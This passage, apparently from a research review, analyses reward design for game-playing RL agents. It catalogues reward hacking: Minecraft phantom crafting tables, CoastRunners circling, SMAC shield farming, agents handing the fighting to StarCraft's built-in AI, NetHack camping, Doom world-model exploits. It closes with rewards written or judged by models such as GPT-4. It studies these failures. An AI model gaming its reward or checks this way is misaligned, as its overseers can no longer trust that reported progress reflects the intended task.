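The discount factor of 0.999 per frame also gave distant rewards little weight. People often need more than 10,000 actions to find a diamond after making an iron pickaxe, and a reward 10,000 actions away keeps only about 0.005% of its value. An agent with a new iron pickaxe would have had almost no incentive to head for a diamond that far away. Human-like habits of digging and exploring could get it part of the way there before the reward had any influence.

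### The crafting table left behind

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that their reward could be deceptive. In their example, an agent that has made a wooden pickaxe can earn its next points most quickly by digging straight down for cobblestone. But this leaves its crafting table on the surface, and it needs a crafting table to turn the cobblestone into a stone pickaxe. It would do better to spend a few seconds picking up the table first.

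Taking the table along sacrifices little reward. At a discount factor of 0.999, a delay of three seconds, or 60 frames, reduces the value of the cobblestone by about 6%. All eleven pieces together are worth 1 point, so the agent loses at most 0.06. With the table at hand, it can make a stone pickaxe worth a full point almost as soon as it has enough stone, so it earns more reward overall. The problem arises during learning, because an agent that has never made a stone pickaxe has experienced the delay but not the benefit.

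The agent did get past this problem, as Baker and colleagues mention that it learned to return to crafting tables it had placed earlier. Training in phases would make the problem worse. In a phase that rewarded only cobblestone, the best policy would be to abandon the table, and further training would strengthen that habit just before a stone-pickaxe phase, when the agent would need the table.

### Items that the agent never crafted

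*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 stories about AI systems that found unexpected solutions, describes another fault that is harder to foresee. The VPT agent that started RL from the foundation model discovered a glitch in Minecraft's recipe book, a menu that lays out the ingredients for an item when the player clicks on it.

To use the glitch, the agent clicks on an item, such as a crafting table, and closes the inventory before the ingredients appear in the crafting grid. The crafting table still shows up in the inventory, although the agent has spent no planks and the game has recorded no crafting event. The agent cannot use the table, but the reward program counts it as obtained and awards the point.

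The agent now has its reward but no working table. Without a table it can't make a wooden pickaxe, and without a pickaxe it can't mine cobblestone, coal or iron, so it can't earn 20 of the 24 points available before the first diamond. The cap on rewarded crafting tables may have made this worse. If the phantom table counted as the one table that earns a reward, a real table made later would earn nothing by itself, and the agent's only incentive to make one would come from later items it had not yet learned to obtain.

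The bug was in the game, but the reward check gave the agent a reason to exploit it. A check for crafting events would have withheld the point, but it would also give nothing for a useful item that the agent found in a chest.

Agents that started from the early-game model did not get stuck on the phantom-table glitch. Dharna and colleagues report that the VPT researchers hypothesized that this model had a stronger tendency to craft things properly, because players constantly make tables and simple tools in the first minutes of a game. Baker and colleagues' figures fit this explanation, since the early-game model made real crafting tables 2.5 times as often. An agent that regularly has a working table also has more chances to discover what it leads to. Once the agent can earn points for stone and iron, making a phantom table gains it at most one point early and loses it many more later. Dharna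 and colleagues suggest that an agent at this stage would abandon the glitch even if it found it again.

This case is encouraging for subtask rewards because later rewards in the chain counteracted a fault in an earlier one, though only for an agent already good enough to reach them. Later rewards would not help with a phantom version of the last item, since none of them depends on it.

### Conflicting accounts of the weaker agent

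The 2022 and 2026 accounts disagree about how far the agent that started from the foundation model got. Baker and colleagues report that it got as far as iron ore and furnaces, with a reward near 13, but never smelted an ingot, probably because its starting policy was so unlikely to smelt one. According to Dharna and colleagues, the agent failed to learn even what it needed for a pickaxe, and the researchers regarded phantom crafting as the main reason.

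The two descriptions can't both fit the same finished agent, because mining iron ore normally requires a stone pickaxe. The glitch may have dominated an earlier run, as Baker and colleagues did run preliminary experiments with different rewards and a stronger KL penalty. Or the story may have changed in the retelling. Jeff Clune is an author of both works, so the later account comes from someone involved in the original research, but it isn't precise in every detail. It describes the early-game model as trained only on early-game footage, whereas Baker and colleagues built that model by training the foundation model further.

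The 2022 paper is better evidence for the published run because it tracks each item throughout training. A reward of 13 is also far above the 4 points for logs, planks, sticks and a table. The glitch is specific enough to be believable, and it suggests that a poor starting policy wasn't the whole problem. An exploitable reward probably contributed in at least some of the training.

### The iron-sword curriculum

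The five-phase iron-sword curriculum trained one of VPT's models on each phase's materials in turn. Its designers ran ten copies of the game at once for 10,000 ticks (twentieths of a second) per phase and calculated rewards every 40 steps. The agent lost 0.1 points for every tick, to discourage dawdling, and 50 for dying. They also added a KL penalty to prevent forgetting by keeping each phase's policy close to that of the phase before.

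With the curriculum, the agent made no meaningful progress towards the sword, even when the designers varied the strength of the KL penalty, the learning rate and another training parameter over several orders of magnitude. Depending on the settings, the agent either kept its original behaviour or deteriorated into random wandering.

They took the agent's resistance as a sign of a mesa-optimizer, a trained model that itself searches for ways to reach an objective, which may differ from the training objective. They thought the VPT model had learned the goal of imitating human players and kept pursuing it despite the new rewards. If they were right, even a well-chosen subtask reward might not displace a goal that the agent already had.

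Several ordinary causes would produce the same behaviour, and the most obvious is too little training. As described, each phase of the sword curriculum ran for 10,000 ticks in each of ten games, which is 100,000 frames, or 83 minutes of play. Baker and colleagues trained their agent on 16.8 billion frames, or about 27 years of play, some 34,000 times as much as all five phases together. Their agent gathered an average of 4.2 million frames for each round of training, and one phase of the curriculum is less than 3% of that. The comparison would be less extreme if the designers meant 10,000 ticks as the length of an episode and ran many episodes, but they do not describe it that way.

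With so little play, the agent would rarely have earned the rewards for most items. Baker and colleagues found that the early-game model makes about one crafting table every two hours. At that rate, an entire phase of ten 10,000-tick games would yield about 0.7 tables. The model made no wooden tools without further training. The designers say that the agent was very unlikely to find the required behaviour by chance, and that the experiment's limited scope makes its failure unsurprising.

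The KL penalty can account for both kinds of failure. Baker and colleagues had already found that a strong penalty stops the agent from improving its reward, and that a weak one lets it forget what it knows. In the sword curriculum, the first would look like repeating old behavior and the second like wandering at random. Trying many strengths doesn't solve the problem if none gives the agent enough successes to learn from. If the agent learns nothing in the first phase, that failure carries into the second, where the penalty keeps it close to a policy that still lacks the skill.

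There is also direct evidence that VPT models' behaviour is not especially hard to change through training. Baker and colleagues' agent went from rarely making a crafting table to making iron pickaxes in most episodes, and without the KL penalty it easily lost its old skills. The designers of the sword curriculum also report that a VPT agent changed its behaviour considerably when they trained it to survive and explore. A fixed inner goal of imitating people ought to have interfered with that training too.

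An experiment would support the mesa-optimizer interpretation only if it showed the agent searching for something. For example, the designers could have blocked the agent's usual route to its supposed goal and watched whether it found another. They observed only that its behaviour didn't change in the direction they wanted, which would also happen if the network had received almost no useful training signal.

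The designers say in one place that the first phase began with the early-game weights, and in another that the model had already learned to obtain a diamond pickaxe. Baker and colleagues' diamond-pickaxe agent could smelt iron in most episodes. If the curriculum started from that agent, rewards for ingots should have been common, and damage to existing skills during the new training would be a more likely cause of the lack of progress than a shortage of rewards.

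### An incentive to die

The designers argued that the agent had no incentive to do anything but the intended subtask, because each phase's reward covered only that subtask. Their two penalties contradict this. They did not publish the following calculation, which relies only on the penalties and the assumption that death ends the episode.

An agent that expects to find no rewarded item loses 0.1 points per tick for as long as it lives. After 500 ticks, or 25 seconds, it has lost 50 points, the same as the penalty for dying. If it has longer than that ahead of it, it does better to die at once. Discounting postpones the break-even point only slightly. With Baker and colleagues' discount factor of 0.999, the cost of surviving n ticks is

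0.1 × (1 − 0.999ⁿ) / (1 − 0.999) = 100 × (1 − 0.999ⁿ)

The agent's total loss reaches 50 points when 0.999ⁿ = 0.5, which takes about 693 ticks, or 35 seconds. An agent that survives indefinitely without an item loses 100 points, twice the 50 it would lose by dying immediately.

A large enough reward for the item would make staying alive worthwhile. If the agent is certain to get the item after 1,000 ticks and can die immediately afterwards, the item must be worth at least 86 points for waiting to be better than dying at the start. If the agent has only a one-in-ten chance of getting it, the item must be worth about 860 points. An inexperienced agent's chances are far lower than one in ten for most of the sword's ingredients, so the incentive to die is strongest early in each training phase, when the agent most needs time to explore.

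Nothing suggests that the agents learned to kill themselves. The designers describe clinging and wandering, and 10,000 ticks may have been too few to learn even these behaviors. An agent also usually can't die instantly, because it has to find a cliff or lava first. But Minecraft agents can die deliberately. The four agents of Faldor and colleagues jumped into the void to leave the dragon's island, because a player who dies there wakes up in bed and the empty island resets.

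The designers could have removed the incentive by dropping the tick penalty, since discounting already makes an item worth more the sooner the agent gets it. They could also have raised the death penalty above 100, the most the tick penalties can total at this discount factor. Without discounting, the death penalty would have to exceed 1,000 to outweigh the tick penalties over a full 10,000 ticks.

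If death made the agent respawn instead of ending the episode, dying would subtract another 50 points without stopping the tick penalties.

### A survival reward that was mostly for exploring

The same designers had more success with an agent trained to survive. They started from the VPT model that had learned to obtain diamond pickaxes, but replaced its item rewards. Agents die more often at night, when monsters appear, and each death restarted the game in daylight, so the agent would have seen too little of the night in ordinary training. The designers therefore started 70% of games after dark.

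The designers reported that the agent learned to travel to new areas, to avoid monsters, drowning and falls, and to behave differently by day and by night. They did not test thoroughly for unwanted behaviour. The table below lists each of their rewards and the number of steps the agent would have to stay alive to earn or lose the same amount.

| Event | Reward | Equivalent in steps alive |
|---|---|---|
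| Staying alive for one step | 0.0002 | 1 |
| Entering an unvisited 4 × 4 block area | 2 | 10,000 |
| Losing one point of health | −2 | 10,000 |
| Discovering a new biome, such as a desert | 100 | 500,000 |
| Dying | −300 | 1,500,000 |

An agent earns 2.4 points for surviving a full VPT episode, which lasts 12,000 steps, or ten minutes. Finding one new biome earns 100 points, as much as staying alive for almost seven hours. An agent that hid in a safe hole for ten minutes would earn little more than one that took a single step into new territory. The survival reward is therefore very unlikely to be what taught the agent to stay alive. The penalties for damage and death are much larger, and an agent that dies also loses its chance to explore.

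Discounting weakens the death penalty too. If the designers kept the discount factor of 0.999, a death 1,100 steps (55 seconds) away counts for only 100 points now. Ignoring anything the agent could have earned later, it would then do better to enter a new biome even if it were certain to die a minute afterwards. The reward favors bold exploration over cautious survival, and a designer who looked only at the agent's total score couldn't tell which it had learned.

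### Hoarding without survival

In their remaining experiment, the designers tested whether an agent would learn to survive if it earned rewards only for collecting things. Surviving should help it collect more, because it would have more time. The agent earned 1 point for each common item such as dirt or wood, 5 for each item such as coal or planks, and 25 for each rare material. It earned nothing for eating, building a shelter or avoiding damage. It started from the same diamond-pickaxe model as the survival agent.

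The agent collected both common and rare materials effectively, but it never learned to eat or build shelters, and it kept dying from hunger or at night. The designers concluded that standard RL may be unable to teach some complex behaviours without demonstrations or rewards for the individual steps. They also thought that the training for diamond pickaxes had narrowed what the agent was likely to try.

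The narrow range plausibly explains part of this, but the discount factor alone could be enough. At 0.999 per step, an item collected ten minutes from now keeps about six millionths of its value. Eating now to survive until then adds almost nothing to the return, so ignoring hunger until very late is close to the best policy. Raising the discount factor would be a simple test of whether survival is really unlearnable here, since at 0.9999 the same item would keep about 30% of its value.

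The item rewards were also easy to collect in bulk. One log makes four planks, so at 5 points per plank it yields 21 points in total, almost as much as a rare material. Twenty planks earn 100 points under this scheme but 1 point under the scheme used by Baker and colleagues, who capped and divided the reward for this reason. An agent can do well by staying near the trees and turning logs into planks, without going on the long expeditions where food and shelter matter.

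## How have game-playing agents earned reward without doing the task?

Reward hacking means earning a high proxy reward without achieving the intended outcome. The phantom crafting tables in Minecraft are one example, and researchers have described many more in other games. In most of the cases below, someone who worked on the agent has explained what it exploited, and often how the team found out and what they changed.

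### Targets that reappear

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players are supposed to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game gives points only for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the researchers trained an agent on the game's score because they assumed that a high score would go with a good race, but the agent went round in circles.

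The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear some time after a boat hits them. It drove in a large circle, timed to hit each target just as it reappeared. Although the agent caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored about 20% more than human players on average, and more than a boat can score by completing the course normally.

Circling earns more than racing because the agent can hit the same targets repeatedly. Suppose the course has 60 targets of equal value and one circle hits three. Twenty circles then earn as much as hitting every target in a race, and each further circle adds to the score. Even an agent that knew the way to the finish would earn more by staying in the lagoon.

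Krakovna and colleagues describe the points for hitting targets in the boat-racing game CoastRunners as a shaping reward that changed the best policy. But OpenAI's account mentions no reward for finishing the race, so the targets seem to have been the entire reward. If so, potential-based shaping would not have helped, because circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly was already the best policy under the task's own reward. The designers would have had to add a reward for finishing and stop rewarding repeated hits on the same target.

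OpenAI did not report a fix for this agent. It suggested training on human demonstrations, since most people would try to finish the race, or having people rate some of the agent's episodes. It also suggested having an agent learn the usual goal of a racing game from many similar games, but warned that the agent could draw the wrong lesson from them.

### Shields that recover

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced SMAC, a set of 14 small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. A separate agent controls each unit on one side and sees only what is near that unit. The game's built-in AI controls the enemy. The agents win by killing every enemy unit before time runs out.

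SMAC can reward agents with just +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls learning from that signal prohibitively hard in most of the battles. The default reward therefore also gives points for damaging and killing enemies. Some enemies are Protoss units, which have shields. An attacker has to remove the shield before it can hurt the unit, and the shield recovers if nobody attacks the unit for a while.

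Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the agents learned to exploit this. When they could have killed a Protoss unit, they repeatedly let its shield recover and then shot the shield down again.

The usual reward values make this attractive. *Shapley Machine* (2025) lists 10 points for each enemy killed and 200 for winning, in addition to the points for damage, with the total scaled to a maximum of 20. If there are five enemies, each with 100 health points and 50 shield points, damage is worth up to 750 points, kills 50 and victory 200. The total is 1,000, so the scaling multiplies each reward by 0.02.

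| Event | Scaled reward |
|---|---|
| Removing one full shield | 1.0 |
| Bonus for killing one enemy | 0.2 |
| Bonus for winning | 4.0 |

Removing four recovered shields earns as much as the bonus for winning. The bonus also comes late. In the battle of three Stalkers against five Zealots, the agents must retreat and shoot for at least 100 steps. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Samvelyan and colleagues used, a victory 100 steps away has a discounted value of only about 1.5. Each kill also removes a shield that could have earned more reward.

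This reward has the same fault as the bicycle reward: agents gain points when a shield goes down but lose none when it recovers. If the designers had subtracted a point for every shield point that recovered, a full cycle would have earned roughly nothing.

Researchers can detect the exploit from the agents' returns. *SMAClite* (2023), which introduced a lightweight version of the challenge, notes that returns should lie between 0 and 20 but can exceed 20 when health and shields regenerate. A return above 20 therefore means that the agents removed some health or shield points again after they regenerated. A win rate that falls while the return rises would be another sign.

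Dharna and colleagues write that the SMAC researchers patched the exploit, but don't explain how. However, *SMAClite* describes returns above 20 as still possible in 2023, which suggests that the default reward continued to count recovered shields. The patch may have been partial or limited to the researchers' own experiments.

### Staying near the surface in NetHack

NetHack is a 1987 dungeon game played in a text terminal. To win, or "ascend", a player has to fetch an amulet from deep in a randomly generated dungeon and bring it back up. Winning takes hundreds of thousands of steps, and a player whose character dies has to start again in a new dungeon.

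*Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports on a competition to build an agent that could ascend, or win the game. The organizers ranked entries by number of ascensions, then by median game score, then by mean score. No agent came close to ascending, so the median score decided the ranking. The winner's median was 5,300, whereas people who ascend score 6.98 million on average.

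Several entries stayed on the top levels of the dungeon, where the monsters are weaker. Ranking by median score encouraged this. A cautious agent that scored 2,000 in every game would rank above a bold one that scored 1,500 in 60% of games and 30,000 in the rest, even though the bold agent's mean would be 12,900. The organisers also made entrants play every type of character, including weak ones such as the Tourist, so keeping weak characters alive mattered more than getting far with strong ones. But characters who don't explore run out of food, and many of them died after fainting from hunger.

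Some agents also quit games early once they had passed a certain score, which saved time in the evaluation. The best neural entry quit 46% of its games.

In the organisers' report on this case, Hambro and colleagues describe the restriction to the top levels as intentional and say that many teams optimised score at the expense of progress. The top three entries overall were hand-written programs that did no learning. The best neural entry also stayed mostly on the first level, but it learned only how to fight, and its designers wrote the rules that decided when to explore. The people who built these entries exploited the scoring system and designed their agents to do so. Dharna and colleagues instead describe agents that learned to "camp" on early levels and kill monsters there. Some fully trained agents may have learned this by themselves, but the published analysis doesn't separate them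 from agents designed to do it.

Hambro and colleagues suggested that future competitions base their ranking on achievements reached during the game. That would reward progress into the dungeon, but these achievements are also milestones, and an agent can do well on milestones while rarely reaching the final goal, as Dreamer did with diamonds.

### Animated flowers in Pokémon Red

Peter Whidden trained an agent to play Pokémon Red, a long role-playing game in which the player travels between towns and collects and battles creatures. The agent can take tens of thousands of actions before it reaches a milestone such as beating a gym leader, so Whidden began with a novelty bonus. His program shrank each screen image, compared it with the images already stored, and rewarded the agent if none was similar enough. It then stored the new image.

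Whidden told Dharna and colleagues that this worked well at first. The agent quickly left its starting room and went outdoors, but then it stopped exploring and stayed in one part of the starting town. Whidden found animated water, flowers and people walking about there, and their combinations kept producing screens that the program had not stored.

A few small animations can produce many different screens. If the water has 8 frames, the flowers have 4, and two people can each stand in 20 places, an agent that never moves can see 8 × 4 × 20 × 20 = 12,800 different screens. The program rewards each screen only once, but the agent can keep earning rewards this way for a long time, and standing still is easier than walking to the next town.

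Whidden fixed the problem by raising the threshold, so that a screen had to differ more from the stored ones to count as new. The animations no longer earned repeated rewards, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map. The fix works only if a new place changes the image more than moving water does. If the threshold is too high, the agent may get no reward for entering a cave that looks like one it has already visited. Dharna and colleagues suggest that an agent told only which objects are present would not have been distracted by the flowers, but warn that it might find a similar distraction among the objects.

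Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, tested more systematically how the definition of "new" affects behaviour. They gave agents in a simulated room with movable boxes a bonus for reaching states they had rarely seen. When a state consisted only of the boxes' positions on the floor, the agents moved around and pushed the boxes a lot. When it also included the boxes' rotation and speed, the agents moved them much less. Perhaps slight turns and nudges then counted as new, so the agents had less reason to push a box across the room. The designer of a novelty bonus still has to decide which differences matter, much like choosing the milestones to reward.

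### Surfing on boxes in hide-and-seek

The main experiment in the same paper was a game of hide-and-seek between one to three hiders and one to three seekers, in an area with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. At each step, the hiders received +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. Neither team was rewarded for using the boxes or ramps. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

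In early versions, the playing area had no edge. The hiders learned to grab a wall and run away with it indefinitely, keeping it between themselves and the seekers. According to Dharna and colleagues, the researchers responded by enclosing the area. They also added a penalty for leaving it, which is 10 points in the published version.

After about 25 million games, the hiders built shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers used ramps to climb in. Ten million games later, the hiders learned to move the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them in place. Baker and colleagues expected this to be the last stage, since it seemed to leave the seekers without any tools.

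After around 380 million games, the seekers started to "surf". They took a box to a locked ramp, climbed the ramp, stepped onto the box and rode it to the hiders' shelter. This worked because an agent's movement action pushes it even when it is not on the ground, and if the agent is holding the box underneath it, the box moves too. Dharna and colleagues call this a bug in the physics simulator, but the original paper's explanation suggests that it came from how the designers had set up movement.

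The hiders responded by learning to lock every box before building their shelter, although teams of one or two often ran out of time. The hiders also found a physics exploit: they pushed a ramp into a corner at the right angle to send it through the wall and out of the seekers' reach.

Whether surfing counts as a failure depends on what the designers wanted. The seekers were supposed to find hiders, and they did. Baker and colleagues count surfing among the six strategies that their method produced, but elsewhere in the paper they list it among the "unwanted behaviors" that future environments should avoid. The seekers' reward matched the goal well enough, but the designers had assumed that agents would move on the ground.

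The team tracked the agents' strategies partly by measuring how far boxes and ramps moved and how many were locked. Surfing appeared only as a slight increase in box movement, which would be hard to interpret without watching a game.

### Letting the built-in AI fight

SMAC had another weakness, which appeared even without subtask rewards. Jakob Foerster, one of its developers, told Dharna and colleagues about the team's first experiments without reward shaping, in which damage and kills earned nothing. The reward rose during training, and the team thought the agents were learning to fight. When the team looked at the behaviour, they found that the agents had learned to run out of the area where the training software controlled them. StarCraft II's built-in AI then took over the units and fought fairly competently.

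The team changed the rules at the boundary so that the built-in AI could no longer step in. In the ordinary game, the built-in AI also makes idle units fight back automatically when attacked. Samvelyan and colleagues switched this off for the agents' units in the published version of SMAC, so that the agents would have to find tactics themselves.

The agents in this case received no subtask rewards, only a reward for the final outcome. A designer might hope that this would prevent reward hacking, but here it did not. The units did win more battles, but the trained agents did not do the fighting.

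Dharna and colleagues say this exploit appeared after the researchers had patched the shield exploit, while Foerster says it appeared in the first experiments without reward shaping. Both could be true if the team started with shaped rewards, but the published account leaves this unclear.

### An agent that exploited its own model of Doom

A world model is a neural network that learns to predict what a game will do next. An agent can train inside the model instead of the real game, which is often faster. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) tested this with the shooting game Doom. The agent's task was to stay alive while monsters threw fireballs at it. One network compressed each frame into a short code, another predicted the next code, and a small controller learned to choose actions using their outputs.

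In early experiments, the agent found a way of moving that, in some games, stopped the simulated monsters from firing at all. If a fireball did begin to form, the agent could make it vanish by moving in a certain way. Agents trained in such a simulation usually got a perfect score of 2,100 there, but did worse than random play in the real game.

The agent could do this partly because the model was accurate only for situations like those in its training data, and the agent gained by steering it into unfamiliar situations, where its predictions were wrong. The controller also received the model's internal memory as an input, like a player who can read the game engine's memory, which made it easier to find movements that disrupt the simulation.

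Ha and Schmidhuber addressed this by making the model less predictable. Their network predicts a range of possible next moments and picks one at random, and a setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. *World Models* (2018), another version of the paper, explains that they chose this kind of network to make the model's faults harder to exploit. A trick that depends on one exact prediction stops working reliably when the prediction varies. The temperature can presumably be too high, since an agent can't learn much from an almost random game.

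Another remedy is to continue training in the real game. The paper mentions earlier work that did this but lost some of the speed that a world model is meant to provide.

### Why the reward functions looked reasonable

Points for hitting targets along a racecourse would have measured racing better if the targets had not reappeared after being hit. Similarly, SMAC uses the same default reward in all 14 battles, but agents can exploit it only when the enemy regenerates. Three of the battles involve only Marines, which have no shields and don't heal by themselves. The enemy therefore has a fixed amount of health to lose, and the agents cannot earn the same damage reward twice.

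Designers can often stop an agent from earning reward without doing the task by changing either the reward or the environment. In CoastRunners, they could reward the agent only once for each target, or they could stop replacing the targets. In hide-and-seek, the researchers changed both by enclosing the area and penalising agents for leaving it.

Reading the reward function can still reveal a risk. Anyone who knew the theorem of Ng and colleagues could have recognised that the one-sided shield reward is unsafe in some environments. They would also have needed to know that shields recover to tell whether StarCraft II was one of them. In NetHack, however, the mismatch was visible from the scoring rules alone. Hambro and colleagues note that some expert players try to ascend with the lowest score they can.

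A separate measure of the task would have exposed most of these exploits, but not all of them.

| Case | A direct measure of the task | Would it reveal the exploit? |
|---|---|---|
| CoastRunners | Races finished | Yes |
| StarCraft II, shields | Battles won | Yes |
| NetHack | Deepest level reached | Yes |
| Pokémon Red | Places visited | Yes |
| Doom | Score in the real game | Yes |
| Hide-and-seek, surfing | Hiders found | No |
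| StarCraft II, leaving the area | Battles won | No |

In the last two cases, the agents achieved the measured outcome in a way the designers had not considered. To rule out such behavior, a designer has to notice it first, usually by watching the agent play.

### How common is this?

These cases show that reward hacking happens in many kinds of game and with several training methods, but not how often it happens. Dharna and colleagues collected 26 stories, of which 10 come from the public record, such as interviews, blog posts and papers, and 16 are new. They publicly asked researchers for cases in which AI had surprised its creators, especially if the behaviour could be seen as unsafe, and approached people they thought might have a good story, so researchers whose agents behaved as intended had nothing to submit.

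Krakovna and colleagues had gathered around 60 examples by 2020, from contributions and existing lists. The two collections both include CoastRunners, and Krakovna worked on both. Neither includes a count of agents trained without any such problem.

The published SMAC results give a rough idea of whether agents use this exploit. Samvelyan and colleagues recommend the shaped reward as the default for every battle, and their best algorithm won more than 95% of test games on the five easiest battles. In one of those battles, three Stalkers and five Zealots face an identical enemy force. Every enemy there has a shield that can recover, so the exploit was available in principle, but the agents still won nearly every game.

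One likely reason is that waiting is dangerous in this evenly matched battle, where some of the enemies are Stalkers and can shoot back. A team of only Stalkers facing only Zealots, which fight at close range, could keep its distance while the Zealots' shields recover. If this explanation is right, agents exploit a faulty reward only where doing so is safe and easy to learn, so counting faulty rewards would overstate how many agents go wrong.

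Anecdotes can also make the problem look rarer than it is, because unnoticed exploits go unreported. The StarCraft team at first took a rising reward as a sign of progress, and would have continued to do so if they had not looked at the games.

The cases also differ in how well they are documented. Baker and colleagues show the same six stages in three independent training runs, so surfing was not a one-off. For CoastRunners, the evidence is a short post about a single agent, and for the shield exploit and Pokémon Red it is a developer's recollection. Details can change in retelling. Dharna and colleagues describe CoastRunners as an Atari game, whereas OpenAI describes it as one of the games it trained on with Universe, its own software for testing agents.

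Controlled experiments can give a failure rate, but so far only for particular rewards. Khabibullaev and Dandekar's one-sided progress bonus failed in every run, but they chose it because they expected it to fail. To estimate how often ordinary subtask rewards go wrong, researchers would have to collect rewards that designers intended to work, train agents on all of them, and inspect the successful runs as closely as the failures.

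## Do rewards written or judged by AI models fit the task better?

Minecraft offers far more tasks than anyone could write rewards for. *MineDojo* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) includes more than 3,000 of them, from shearing a sheep to building a haunted house with a zombie inside. For 1,581 of these, a program can test for success by reading the game's internal state. The other 1,560 have no such test. Fan and colleagues wrote step-by-step rewards for only a small subset of the tasks because each one took so much work.

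Researchers have therefore used AI models with prior knowledge of the game to produce rewards. Such a model can score the agent's behavior, write the reward program, or compare pairs of events to train another network that provides the reward. The resulting reward is still a proxy, and an agent can exploit it as it can a hand-written one.

### Scoring video against a sentence

Fan and colleagues trained a network called MineCLIP on 640,000 short clips from narrated Minecraft videos, each paired with the narrator's words at that moment. MineCLIP takes the agent's latest 16 frames and a sentence describing the goal, and outputs a score for how well they match. The agent receives that score as a reward while it plays, so a new task requires only a new sentence.

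Fan and colleagues tested MineCLIP on eight tasks with a success test, and also rewarded the agent for passing it. The figures are success rates in percent.

| Task | Success reward only | Hand-written step rewards | MineCLIP and success reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 0.0 | 62.8 | 64.5 |
| Hunt a cow | 0.3 | 48.3 | 83.5 |
| Shear a sheep | 0.0 | 52.3 | 12.1 |
| Hunt a sheep | 0.3 | 41.9 | 8.1 |
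| Fight a spider | 47.8 | 87.5 | 80.5 |
| Fight a zombie | 8.8 | 49.8 | 47.3 |
| Fight a pigman | 0.0 | 13.6 | 1.6 |
| Fight an enderman | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

The success reward alone averages 7%, the hand-written rewards 45% and MineCLIP 37%. Fan and colleagues found no significant difference between the last two (p = 0.40) and called them comparable. But with eight tasks and three training runs each, the test could easily miss a real difference, and MineCLIP scored more than 30 points lower on both sheep tasks.

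They also trained agents on four tasks without a success test, such as finding an ocean and digging a hole. For these tasks, MineCLIP supplied the whole reward and was also used to classify attempts as successes or failures. To check its accuracy, people selected 100 successful and 100 failed recordings for each task, and MineCLIP classified almost all of them correctly. But a classifier that is accurate on ordinary successes and failures can still misclassify behaviour that an agent has found by maximising the classifier's score.

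### Newer judges

More recent projects use general-purpose models as judges. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent for three-dimensional game worlds that practises on tasks Google's Gemini model proposes and scores. Gemini does the scoring because the project can't rely on hand-written rewards or on access to each game's internal state. The agent's scores rose with this training.

In *VLM-AR3L*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often such judges are right by giving each model pairs of images from a task and asking which was closer to the goal. On four Minecraft tasks, Gemini 2.0 Flash chose correctly 76% to 82% of the time. MineCLIP did so 39% to 56% of the time, about the same as guessing, though single images may have put it at a disadvantage because it was built for 16-frame clips.

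Chen and colleagues used a model's choices to train two reward networks. One scores each image. The other compares the current image with one from a few steps earlier and outputs +1 for a confident prediction that the agent has made progress, −1 for a confident prediction that it has slipped back, and 0 otherwise. The agent's reward is a weighted average of the two outputs.

The comparison helps in tasks where no position is closest to the goal. In a test where the agent had to keep moving clockwise round a ring, agents learned with the comparison but failed with the image scores. The comparison also penalizes lost progress, unlike the bicycle reward. An agent might still exploit it by retreating too slowly for the network to make a confident prediction, which incurs no penalty, and then advancing quickly to earn +1.

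Agents trained on the combined reward milked a cow in 95% of tests, compared with 38% for those trained on a hand-written step reward. They did worse at fighting spiders (85% against 99%) and about equally well at shearing sheep and hunting cows. Each figure comes from only 15 test episodes, played by the best saved version of each agent. The hand-written cow reward may also have been poor, since rewarding only success worked just as well.

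### Rewards written as code

A network's score comes without an explanation, so a designer who dislikes the resulting behaviour can't easily see what to change. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Auto MC-Reward*, had GPT-4, a language model, write the reward as a short Python program instead. The program receives the distance to the nearest visible block of each type, changes in the inventory, the agent's health and its past positions. It returns the sign of two quantities: "sparse", for success or a disaster such as death, and "dense", for progress along the way. The reward at each step is

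R = sgn(sparse) + 0.1 · sgn(dense)

GPT-4 also reviews the code up to three times for errors and for mismatches with the stated plan. After the agent has trained, GPT-4 reads the last 32 steps of ten failed episodes and suggests why they failed. The cycle then starts again.

Li and colleagues describe how GPT-4 revised a reward program several times for an agent searching for diamonds underground. The first program rewarded movement, and the agent learned to go back and forth on the spot. GPT-4 changed the reward to favour unvisited places. The agent was still dying in lava, so GPT-4 added a penalty for having lava in view. The agent then looked up or down to keep the lava out of sight, which stopped it from exploring. GPT-4 then restricted how far the agent could tilt its view, and the agent learned to turn away from lava and continue searching.

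Li and colleagues fixed the sizes of the two rewards to keep them in proportion, but the dense reward can still add up to more than the reward for success. With their discount factor of 0.99, an agent that earns 0.1 at every step collects as much in 11 steps as it would for finding a diamond immediately. If it continues indefinitely, its discounted total approaches 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10.

The revisions mattered more than the first draft. The table shows results for the diamond search, where success means getting within two blocks of visible diamond ore.

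| Training | Success | Escapes from lava |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only, before RL | 38.9% | 46.8% |
| RL with GPT-4's reward program | 35.1% | 30.4% |
| With code review | 40.5% | 40.7% |
| With analysis of failures | 43.1% | 64.8% |
| With both | 45.2% | 70.0% |

Without review or failure analysis, RL made the agent slightly worse. The complete method raised success at reaching a tree on the plains from 2.5% to 73.4%. MineCLIP reached 65.6% there but only 40.5% underground, where most scenes look alike. Li and colleagues give these rates without margins of error.

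At 20 steps per second, 32 steps cover 1.6 seconds of an episode that can last 50 minutes. That is long enough to show an agent walking into lava, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that a clip this short can miss slower failures, such as circling a lava pool or never reaching new areas.

### How the first draft goes wrong

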